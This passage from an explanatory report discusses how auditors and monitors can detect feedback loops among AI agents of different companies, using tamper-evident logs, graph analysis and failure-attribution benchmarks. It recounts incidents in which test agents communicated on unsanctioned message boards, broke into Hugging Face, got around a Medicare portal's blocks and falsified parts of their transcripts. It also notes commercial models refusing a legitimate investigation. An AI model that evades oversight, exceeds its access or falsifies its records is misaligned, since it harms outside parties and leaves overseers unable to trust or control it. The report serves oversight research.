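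Companies also have to register records promptly, because a receipt shows only that a record existed when the service registered it. A retailer that registered A's orders once a month would have weeks to edit them first. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the log's sequence may not match the order in which companies issued their statements, so it isn't reliable evidence of when they did so.

#### Measured costs and a first product

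Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that links records of an agent's actions in a chain, groups them into hash trees and posts a hash for each group to a public blockchain. It detected every simulated edit, deletion, reordering and fork, without false alarms. On synthetic workloads, it added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about five seconds of processing and 51 MB of storage for 100,000 events. Posting one hash for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, based on transactions on a test network.

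These results suggest that overhead is a weak reason not to keep a tamper-evident log, though it could be higher for real workloads. However, if an attacker takes over the machine, the recorder can protect earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues also explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Where two companies have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The blockchain is for parties that never agreed on whom to trust, which could describe the supplier and the forecaster if they have no contract with each other.

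At least one vendor has announced a commercial version. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, Traefik planned a gateway that commits fingerprints of its logs to a transparency log, with release due by 30 September 2026. Customers could let an auditor control the witness, which would never receive the logs' contents. Traefik also claims that the audit record is unsampled, which would avoid companies keeping different traces. The announcement includes no measurements to support any of these vendor claims.

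### Two records of the same order

Every arrow in the loop has a company at each end, so two companies should have a record of it. Suppose the auditor compares their records of A's orders:

| Order | Retailer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 crates | 100 crates |
| Second | 120 crates | 120 crates |
| Third | 144 crates | 144 crates |
| Fourth | No entry | 173 crates |

The retailer's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. The mismatch proves that the two logs can't both be complete and accurate, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. There are at least four explanations:

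- A placed the order through a route that its recorder doesn't cover.
- The retailer's log dropped the entry.
- The buyer placed the order using A's login.
- The supplier invented the order.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent's signed log shows three emails and the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the agent's account. A record of which program sent the email could settle the question.

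Zhao's formal argument assumes that the independent record is accurate. That is reasonable for a mail gateway that a different team runs, but less so for a supplier that gets paid for every crate. The auditor of the loop therefore can't simply trust the supplier's record. If the supplier can produce the fourth order with A's signature, it probably didn't invent the order, although the buyer might still have used A's key. A delivery note for 173 crates would show that the goods arrived, but not who ordered them.

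The logs also have to contain the same details. Zhao points out that a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but the minimum fields include the requested action and not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. If two companies' logs had only those fields, both could show that A placed an order while the companies disagreed about whether it was for 100 crates or 1,000.

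### Why omissions are harder to detect

When someone alters a registered record, the auditor can compare it with its original hash. A record that nobody wrote never had a hash.

Zhao gives a short proof of this using two possible histories. In A's case, A places three permitted orders in the first history and logs them all. In the second, A also places a fourth order that breaks the rules and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, including its signatures and receipts. Any test that reads only this log must give the same result for both histories, so a test that finds all of A's orders permitted would be wrong about the second. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the numbers run 1, 2, 3 in both.

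Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint, in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The test was small and used planted errors, but it shows that a hash chain can miss errors that enter a log before hashing starts.

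If the retailer claims that A never orders more than 150 crates at a time, one authenticated order for 173 disproves it. To prove the claim, the auditor would need an independent record of every order, because A's own log could omit larger orders.

The surest remedy is to make the action impossible without a record. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that companies can register some statements and withhold others, and they advise recipients to reject statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. If B refused every order without a receipt, A couldn't place an unregistered one. The auditor would still have to check that B enforced the rule, perhaps by comparing the receipts with the crates that left the warehouse. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to a public web page that C reads without asking anyone.

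Legal duties to keep logs don't necessarily produce an independent record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, and the first of these duties applies from December 2027. But as Zhao notes, the article doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### What the IETF draft leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that they can't deal with a service that refuses to keep records. Such a service weakens the evidence even where it doesn't hide the loop. If the forecaster keeps nothing, the other two companies' files still contain all three arrows, but only A's orders to B are recorded at both ends. Only the supplier would have evidence that B's reports reached C, and only the retailer would have evidence that C's forecasts reached A.

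The draft also offers no solution if the operators of every part collude. If all three companies and the auditing services agree beforehand to leave out A's fourth order, their records will match. Collusion that starts later is easier to expose, since the companies would have to account for receipts that already exist. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several transparency services and checking that they agree, so that corrupting one service isn't enough.

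An authentic record also doesn't reveal an agent's aims. The auditor may be certain that A read a forecast of shortage and then ordered 173 crates, but not know whether A was trying to keep the product in stock or pursuing something else. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly because it varies between model versions and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Even if the retailer logged and signed A's reasoning, the signature would prove that the text was unaltered, but not that it described why A placed the order.

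## Reconstructing a loop from incomplete records

An auditor who has trustworthy records from at least some of the companies can start looking for loops in them. The work has five steps:

1. Merge the records into one list of events, counting a message once if both companies logged it.
2. Resolve identities, so that each agent has one name throughout.
3. Draw the interaction graph.
4. Find the cycles in the graph.
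5. Test whether each cycle amplifies what passes around it.

Giving A two names makes the loop look like a line, and an auditor can also create a false loop by giving two agents the same name. Suppose the northern copy of A orders crates without reading any forecasts, while the southern copy reads forecasts only to plan staff rotas. If the auditor calls both of them A, the graph shows A → B → C → A, although no forecast reaches the copy that orders crates. It makes sense to draw the graph both with the copies separate and with them merged, and to be more sceptical of a loop that appears only in the merged version.

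### From a line of events to a ring of agents

A trace can't contain a cycle of events. Each event's parent is something that happened earlier, so following the parents always leads further back in time and never returns to the starting event. In the version of the loop where each company pushes its output to the next, the trace is a line:

A orders 100 crates → B reports lower stock → C forecasts a shortage → A orders 120 crates

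The two orders are different events, so the ring appears only when the auditor groups events by agent. This grouping puts both orders at point A and gives A → B → C → A.

Grouping discards the times, so the auditor should then go back to the events and check that at least one chain of them passes through A, B, C and A again in that order.

A ring of three agents is easy to spot in a drawing, but with thousands of agents, the auditor can look for strongly connected components. These are groups in which each agent can reach every other by following arrows, and to which no other agent can be added without breaking that property. Two agents on the same cycle can reach each other, so every cycle lies inside a single component.

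To see how this works, add two more points to the graph: a weather service that C reads, and a delivery firm that B instructs. The auditor starts at A and follows the arrows forwards, then starts at A again and follows them backwards:

| Point | Reachable from A | Can reach A |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery firm | Yes | No |
| Weather service | No | Yes |

B and C are in A's component because they have "yes" in both columns. The other two influence the loop or are affected by it, but they aren't part of it.

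Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method, finds all the components in one pass through the graph. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points plus the number of arrows, so a graph with a million agents and ten million arrows should take an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. Listing every cycle can take far longer, because ten agents that all influence one another form one component but 1,112,073 cycles. The auditor should therefore find the components first and search for individual cycles only inside those that look suspicious. Getting the records is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

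### Which cycles amplify

A cycle in the graph is only a candidate for a harmful loop. If agent A orders from agent B and B confirms the order, the two form a cycle, so a graph of ordinary business will contain many cycles.

To test a cycle, the auditor estimates each agent's response, which is the strength of the signal it passes on divided by the strength of the signal it received. The loop gain is the product of the responses around the cycle. In the three-company loop, each response is 1.063, so the gain is about 1.20.

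If a signal starts at strength *s* and the gain is *g*, its strength after *n* rounds is *s* × *gⁿ*. This grows without limit if *g* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if *g* is between 0 and 1. A shrinking loop can still do some damage. With a gain of 0.8, an extra order of 100 crates leads to further extra orders of 80, 64 and so on. Including the first order, these add up to 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 crates.

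A response can also be negative. For example, A might order less when C predicts a shortage because A expects high prices. One negative response makes the product negative, so the signal alternates between too high and too low. These swings still grow if the gain is below −1.

Each company can estimate its own agent's response from its own files. The retailer has both the forecasts A received and the orders A placed, so it could report that estimate to the auditor instead of handing over its logs. But small errors compound. If each response of 1.063 could be off by 0.08 either way, the gain could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.49, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the loop was growing.

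Testing loops one at a time can also mislead. Suppose B's stock reports reach A by two routes, through the forecaster and through a wholesaler's agent, and each route forms a loop with a gain of 0.6. If both take the same time and A adds their effects together, an extra 100 crates comes back as 60 + 60 = 120, so the loops together amplify a change that either alone would shrink. If the wholesaler kept no records, the auditor would see only one loop with a gain of 0.6 and might conclude it was harmless.

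### When some companies keep no records

Let *c* be the probability that a company keeps usable records and gives them to the auditor. If the three companies decide independently, all three do so with probability *c*³.

The auditor can manage with less, because an arrow goes missing only if the companies at both ends are silent. In a ring of three, the auditor can therefore draw every arrow as long as no more than one company is silent, which has probability

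*c*³ + 3*c*²(1 − *c*)

The second term covers the three cases where exactly one company is silent. A longer ring can still be reconstructed when several companies are silent, as long as no two of them are neighbours.

| Companies in the ring | *c* | All take part | Every arrow has at least one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 51% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 11% | 71% |

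These figures leave out losses from sampling. They also depend on the companies deciding independently whether to take part, which is doubtful because a law or a marketplace's rules might bring in all three at once. If all three companies took part in 80% of rings and none did in the rest, the auditor would have complete records for 80% of rings rather than 51%, but could draw every arrow for only 80% rather than 90%.

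Records can show every link in a loop without showing that a signal travelled all the way around it. If the forecaster, C, provides no records, nothing in the other two companies' files shows that a particular stock report changed a particular forecast. C might have ignored the reports and predicted the shortage from the weather.

A company that shares no records can still help if its software forwards the trace context, which doesn't require it to store anything. If the identifier that B sent with its report arrives at A with the forecast, the auditor knows that C produced the forecast while handling that report. This doesn't prove that the report changed the forecast, but it narrows the question considerably.

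### A price spiral with no shared identifier

Sometimes no company supplies logs and the agents share no identifier, so the auditor has only the agents' public behaviour. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reconstructs a pricing loop from such evidence. Eisen's biology laboratory wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed two new copies from the sellers profnath and bordeebook, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both prices were nearly $2.8 million, and by the end of that day bordeebook's was $3,536,675.57.

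Eisen divided one price by the other. On the first day, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's, and after the latest rise it was 1.270589 times profnath's again. He kept watching and found the other half of the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The loop gain is

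0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so the prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. The two multipliers fit the prices remarkably well. Starting from $1,730,045.91 and applying them in turn gives $3,536,674 after five multiplications, less than two dollars from the price Eisen saw. Ten rounds after the first sighting, on 18 April, bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. If the spiral began at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, it had been running for about 45 days before Eisen's laboratory noticed it.

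Each rule is fairly sensible by itself. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. Together, the rules were enough to cause the spiral because their multipliers had a product above 1 and neither price had a limit.

On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported a price of $237.19 on 23 April. The price was clearly climbing again, but the old multipliers don't produce exactly $237.19 from $106.23, so someone may have changed a setting.

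This was an unusually easy case. The prices were public, there were only two sellers, and neither rule changed or contained any randomness. Eisen could also see the order in which the prices changed during the day. With one reading a day, he would have seen two prices rising together at a fixed ratio, which could also happen if both sellers followed some third price.

### Inferring influence from noisy data

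A uses other data besides the forecasts, and its responses vary. Its orders would therefore be much harder to analyze than the book prices, so the auditor needs statistics.

One common approach is a test devised by the economist Clive Granger, which asks whether the past of one series helps to predict another. For the arrow from C to A, the auditor might fit this equation:

order today = *a* + *b* × order yesterday + *d* × forecast yesterday + error

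The auditor fits the equation with and without the forecast. If including the forecast reduces the errors by more than chance would, the forecasts "Granger-cause" the orders. The number *d* estimates how many crates A adds for each extra unit of predicted shortage. If the same test also supports the other two arrows, the three form a candidate loop. Despite its name, the test establishes only that one series helps to predict another.

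A Hawkes model, also called a self-exciting model, suits events that happen at irregular times. It assumes that each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In a simple version, the rate of events at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times *tᵢ*. Each event raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. The ratio α/β estimates how many further events each event triggers directly. If it is 0.8, one event leads to an average of five, including itself. If it is above 1, the events can multiply without limit. With several agents, the model estimates a ratio for each pair in each direction, and the product of the ratios around a ring plays the same role as the loop gain.

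But a basic Hawkes model would miss the growth in A's orders. A places one order per round, whether for 100 crates or 619, so the number of events doesn't grow. The auditor would need a version that includes the size of each event.

#### Imitations of a loop

With both methods, a common cause such as a heatwave can look like influence. If C read the weather report in the morning and A read it in the afternoon, C's forecasts would predict A's orders even if A had never read them. The auditor can add the weather to the equation, but only if someone has thought of it and has the data.

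A shared underlying model is a less obvious common cause. Agents from two companies may run on the same language model and respond to the same news in the same way, even if one reads it an hour after the other. An update to the model could also change both agents' behaviour on the same day. To check for this, the auditor can look at agents that run on the same model but have no contact with the loop. If their orders rise too, the shared model becomes a more likely explanation.

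An outage can provide a better test. If C is offline for a day and A's orders keep growing at the same rate, C's forecasts probably weren't driving them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) relied on an outage in a similar way to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts about AI consciousness seemed to have originated with the agents themselves. The paper used the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those with a human behind them, and traced the consciousness narrative to agents with clear signs of human involvement. When a security breach forced the site offline and reset the agents' logins, the two groups came back differently, which supported the classification.

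Autonomous agents on Moltbook formed few loops. They returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on human social networks, and activity in a thread fell by more than half within one level of replies. This suggests a gain well below 1, although it is weak evidence about agents that have orders to place.

Testing many agents also produces false arrows. Among 100 agents there are 9,900 possible arrows. If the auditor tests all of them at the usual 5% threshold and no agent influences any other, about 495 will appear by chance, or roughly five per agent. If they fall at random, they will almost certainly join nearly all the agents into one strongly connected component. The auditor could use a much stricter threshold, which requires a longer record, or test only pairs with other evidence of contact, such as a contract or a logged call.

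### How well software can read agents' logs

Even with good logs, someone has to work out which event mattered. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this when a team of agents fails at a task. In this exercise, called failure attribution, the model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The usual starting point is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, nearly half an hour per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The paper tested three simple methods using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best method for naming the agent that caused the failure averaged 53.5% accuracy, and the best for naming the step averaged 14.2%. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and was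 close to zero for naming the step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Ten rounds of the three-company loop would produce at least 30 events, and many more if B served other customers at the same time.

Newer systems do considerably better. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, compared recent models and specialised systems on four sets of logs, using some results from other papers. The best scores were:

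| Logs | Naming the agent | Naming the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 68% | 29% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 68% | 48% |
| Who&When Pro | 69% | 72% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |

No system was best throughout, and four of the eight scores come from Su and colleagues' own system. The high score for steps on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how its makers produced the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This method makes the labels unusually reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one that arose naturally.

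Identifying the agent is generally easier than identifying the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge identified the right agent in 59.77% of the hand-built system's logs but the right step in only 6.90%. Other approaches try to use the order and structure of events. *StepFinder* (2026) found that models designed for sequences generally beat language-model judges. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), comes closest to the auditor's task because it builds a graph of causes from an ordinary log. In Su and colleagues' comparison, it identified the right step in 17% of the hand-built system's logs and 37% of the others.

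#### What missing inputs cost

The best evidence on incomplete records comes from TraceElephant, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. They recorded what each component received as well as what it produced, then hid parts of the record from the software that had to find the failure:

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
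|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without task and system details | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The auditor is in a similar position when the forecaster provides nothing, because the retailer can supply C's forecasts but not everything C read before making them. These results suggest that the auditor would still have a fair chance of identifying the responsible agent but would often get the step wrong. Letting the software rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy in identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%. Doing this between companies would require access to the other company's agent.

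Chen and colleagues also found that early mistakes could be much harder to locate. In one system, the software identified the step containing the mistake in 8% of cases when that step fell in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it fell in the last third. A loop may start with a small order that looks normal, so its beginning could be similarly hard to find.

#### What the scores leave out

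Some of the reported accuracy may have little to do with reading the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared attribution methods with rules that ignore the logs' content, such as always naming the last step. On logs where the agent mostly failed by giving up, that rule was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels put the decisive step where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. But they found that several published systems did clearly better than such rules on other logs.

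They also tested detectors that look for an agent repeating itself within a run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, cycle detection scored 0.67, while counting the steps scored 0.72. This is weak evidence against looking for loops between companies, because an agent can give up without repeating anything.

Expert labelers may also disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected 289 logs and allowed several views of which steps caused a failure, because people can make different assumptions about what the agents should have done.

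A feedback loop fits the idea of a decisive step even less well. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose the auditor "corrects" A's sixth order from 249 crates back to 100. The gain is still 1.20, so growth resumes and A orders 249 crates again five rounds later. Stopping the growth requires reducing one of the responses, which may mean changing how an agent behaves at every step. The cut to $106.23 had the same weakness, because it changed a price but not necessarily the rules that had raised it.

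## Real-time monitoring: where the monitor stands and what it sees

By the time an auditor reconstructs the loop from logs, the retailer may have a warehouse full of crates it can't sell. A real-time monitor checks each action as it happens, so it could stop A's fourth order before it reaches the supplier.

The monitor has to decide immediately whether to let an action through, block it or hold it for a person. Chan and colleagues compare it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once, whereas chat logs are for later study. Because the monitor has to recognise problems as they happen, they think it works best for clear rules, such as bans on certain activities or on leaking sensitive data, and limits on tools and usage. A monitor can apply "Order no more than 250 crates" to a single order, but it can't do the same with "Don't take part in a feedback loop",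 because an order for 120 crates looks the same inside a loop as outside it.

A monitor can also flag anything unusual, but it needs a record of what is usual. To save space and protect privacy, it might keep only a running average and move it halfway towards each new order. Suppose A has always ordered 100 crates and the loop then begins. Orders of 120, 144, 173 and 207 crates are 20%, 31%, 36% and 38% above the average at the time. The average rises with the orders, so the gap never reaches 40%, and a monitor set to flag anything 50% above average would never flag them, however large they became. The fixed limit of 250 would at least stop the seventh order, for 299.

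### Four places to put a monitor

The retailer, as A's provider, has the fullest view of A. Its monitor can read the forecasts A receives, A's written reasoning and the orders A sends. It could flag an order above the limit, or reasoning in which A plans to split a large order into small ones. It can block the order or pause all forty copies of A. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent until the provider has checked that the user approves, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. This check would help less in the loop, because the buyer sees the same alarming forecast as A and would probably approve. The retailer's monitor can't see B's stock reports to C.

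If another company hosts the language model inside A, that company handles much of the same text. If it also hosts the models inside B and C, the messages shown by all three arrows pass through its computers. But it would receive them as confidential data from three separate customers, and it may have promised not to compare them.

A gateway between agents and tools shows less about each agent but more about the group as a whole. The retailer could route every call from all forty copies through one gateway, which could total the crates they order, limit how often they fetch forecasts and block calls to any tool that isn't on an approved list. To total the crates, it has to read the body of each order, not just the headers. The gateway can stop a call before it leaves the company, but it doesn't see A's reasoning, what the supplier does with the order, or any call A makes by another route,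 such as a web browser.

The called service sees the agents of many companies, but only in their dealings with that service. The supplier can compare A's orders with those of its other customers and refuse, reduce or delay them. It can't see the forecast that prompted an order, and it can't pause A, which may order elsewhere. DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, had a similar problem. According to a report by independent researchers, described in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. After the wiki's moderators started removing the message-board pages in June, an agent used a backup page to share a way around the deletions. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggests the agents were OpenAI's, although anyone can choose such a name.

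A network company that handles traffic for many websites, such as Cloudflare, has the widest view. Suppose the supplier and the forecaster both use it, and timers wake A and C to fetch what they need. A's orders and C's requests for stock reports then go through the network company to the supplier's site, and A's requests for forecasts go through it to the forecaster's site, so all three arrows are in its traffic. It could flag an agent that visits both sites in a regular rhythm, and slow down or block the visits.

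But to find the loop, the network company would have to compare the traffic of two customers, who may not have agreed to this. It would also have to recognise A at both sites. Even then, it would not know whether C's forecasts depended on the stock reports. If the supplier sent those reports to C over a private connection, the network company would miss that arrow.

### Signals about groups of agents

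Some behaviour is a problem only when many agents do it. For example, Chan and colleagues note that many agents moving money or data quickly at the same time could crash a market or overload a server. They suggest using agent identifiers to track which agents interact and raising a flag when a measure of their joint activity passes a threshold.

One such measure is correlation. If the prices set by supposedly independent agents move together, the agents may be colluding. If all forty copies of A raise their orders on the same morning, they may be reacting to the same forecast. The cause could also be a heatwave or an update to a shared model, so a correlation is only a reason to look more closely.

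A monitor can also count calls between the same two agents and flag a sudden increase, such as A going from fetching one forecast a day to fifty in an hour. This would catch a loop that speeds up, but not the one in the example, where only the size of the orders grows.

A third measure is the number of different agents that contact one service. A sudden increase is easiest to see from the service itself, or from a network company that carries traffic to it, because each provider sees only its own agents. The count is only as accurate as the agents' identifiers, since agents can share a login or change their keys.

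#### Below every limit, above the safe total

Suppose five retailers each have an agent like A, and all five are caught in loops that grow by 20% a round. Three buy from the supplier and two from a competitor. Both suppliers ship from the same warehouse, which can safely handle 1,000 crates a round. Each company has set an alarm at a level that seems sensible given its own normal business:

| Order | Each retailer (alarm above 250) | Supplier (alarm above 700) | Competitor (alarm above 500) | Warehouse (safe up to 1,000) |
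|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 173 | 519 | 346 | 865 |
| Fifth | 207 | 621 | 414 | **1,035** |
| Sixth | 249 | **747** | 498 | **1,245** |
| Seventh | **299** | **897** | **598** | **1,495** |

In the fifth round the total is above the safe level, but none of the seven companies' alarms has gone off. The supplier's goes off one round later, and the retailers' two rounds later. If someone else runs the warehouse, they may find out only when they can't load the lorries.

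The companies could prevent this by choosing limits that add up to no more than 1,000, such as 200 crates for each of the five retailers. But then a retailer that needs 250 can't have them even on a day when the others order almost nothing. The limits would also have to shrink if a sixth retailer joined, and somebody would have to know that it had joined. Sharing the running total would allow looser limits, but competitors would have to reveal something about their orders.

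#### A good monitor with mostly false alarms

At high volume, even an accurate monitor can bury its staff in false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million interactions a day, of which 100 belong to a harmful loop. It flags 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful and flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless and flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alert in a hundred is real. If a person needs three minutes to check each alert, checking a day's alerts takes 505 hours, which is a full day's work for 63 people. Reid and colleagues say that one way multi-agent systems fail is that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

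Blocking every flagged action automatically would stop nearly 10,000 harmless transactions a day, though it would save staff time. A better remedy is to require two signals before raising an alert, such as a rise in both order size and the correlation between agents. If each signal has the same error rates as before and the errors are independent, the monitor catches 98 of the harmful interactions and raises about 100 false alarms, which staff could check in 10 hours. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since a heatwave would raise both order size and correlation.

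### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the data.

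OpenAI's incident report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supply most of the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to an improvised board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had compromised an internal system, and took it offline |
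| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents started the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack but didn't know which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI's staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

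OpenAI was in about the best position a monitor could have, because it ran all the agents and the system that hosted the board. Its tools raised alerts before the attack, so part of the failure came after detection, when people had to decide what an alert meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' communication.

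A group-level signal might have made that decision easier. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. The outage in early July also resulted from heavy agent activity. But the same system supplied the agents with software packages, so a monitor would have had to separate legitimate package requests from messages.

#### Would the new monitor have caught it?

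OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. Before the incident, it had focused this monitoring on agents that write code inside the company rather than on research tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not extend to checking OpenAI's report.

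Under the new procedure, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule would probably have required the on-call staff of 27 June to stop the test. The rule is practical when a pause only delays an experiment. It would be much harder to apply to orders between companies, where each false alarm could leave a shop without stock.

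A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts on a small scale by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile from the published accounts, but they strengthen the case for a recorder separate from the agent.

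#### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though it could see only the agents' activity on its own systems. Its monitor uses language models to separate security signals from daily noise, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says it had to correlate thousands of faint signals, with the successful path hidden among thousands of failed attempts. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

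It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Any service that plans to use another company's model as a monitor could face the same refusal during an incident.

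Hugging Face detected the attack well but still didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing their findings.

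### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026, while researching medical spending, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, after another 29 days, but used a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it starts from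 18 June. Faster detection could have shortened the first 54 days, but the rest of the delay was in notifying the right people.

The portal's own defences did no better. They repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got around the blocks, and the government learned of the breach from OpenAI. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

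OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could not have done this if it had relied on a monitor that kept no records. Chan and colleagues count the privacy of keeping no records as an advantage of monitoring, but it has a real drawback. A company that stores no logs has to recognise a problem as it happens, when it may not yet know what the problem looks like.

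### Why an attack is easier to notice than a loop

In both incidents, the agents belonged to one provider and the other party was a service, so neither shows how monitors perform when agents of different providers react to one another. The incidents do suggest that a provider can miss harmful behaviour by its own agents even with full access to their activity. They can't show how often this happens, because undiscovered incidents are not on record.

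The loop would also be harder for a monitor to recognise. OpenAI's agents broke rules and entered systems they had no permission to use, whereas A, B and C each do what their companies want, using valid logins and the proper channels. A monitor built to detect intrusions would probably let every order through.

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI had a specific set of credentials to ask about. In the loop, the supplier would have no reason to call the forecaster, because it has only seen a good customer ordering more.

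## Pooling records across companies

The supplier and the forecaster have no reason to compare their records. Someone with an ongoing right to see both sets could compare them without needing a specific reason, but it is less clear who should have that role and who should pay for it.

### Four ways to bring the records together

With a central repository, every company routinely sends copies of its records to one place. An auditor can then ask questions that nobody planned for, such as which agents form rings, because the repository already holds records from companies that nobody suspects. The companies pay for this continuously, even in years when no one queries the records.

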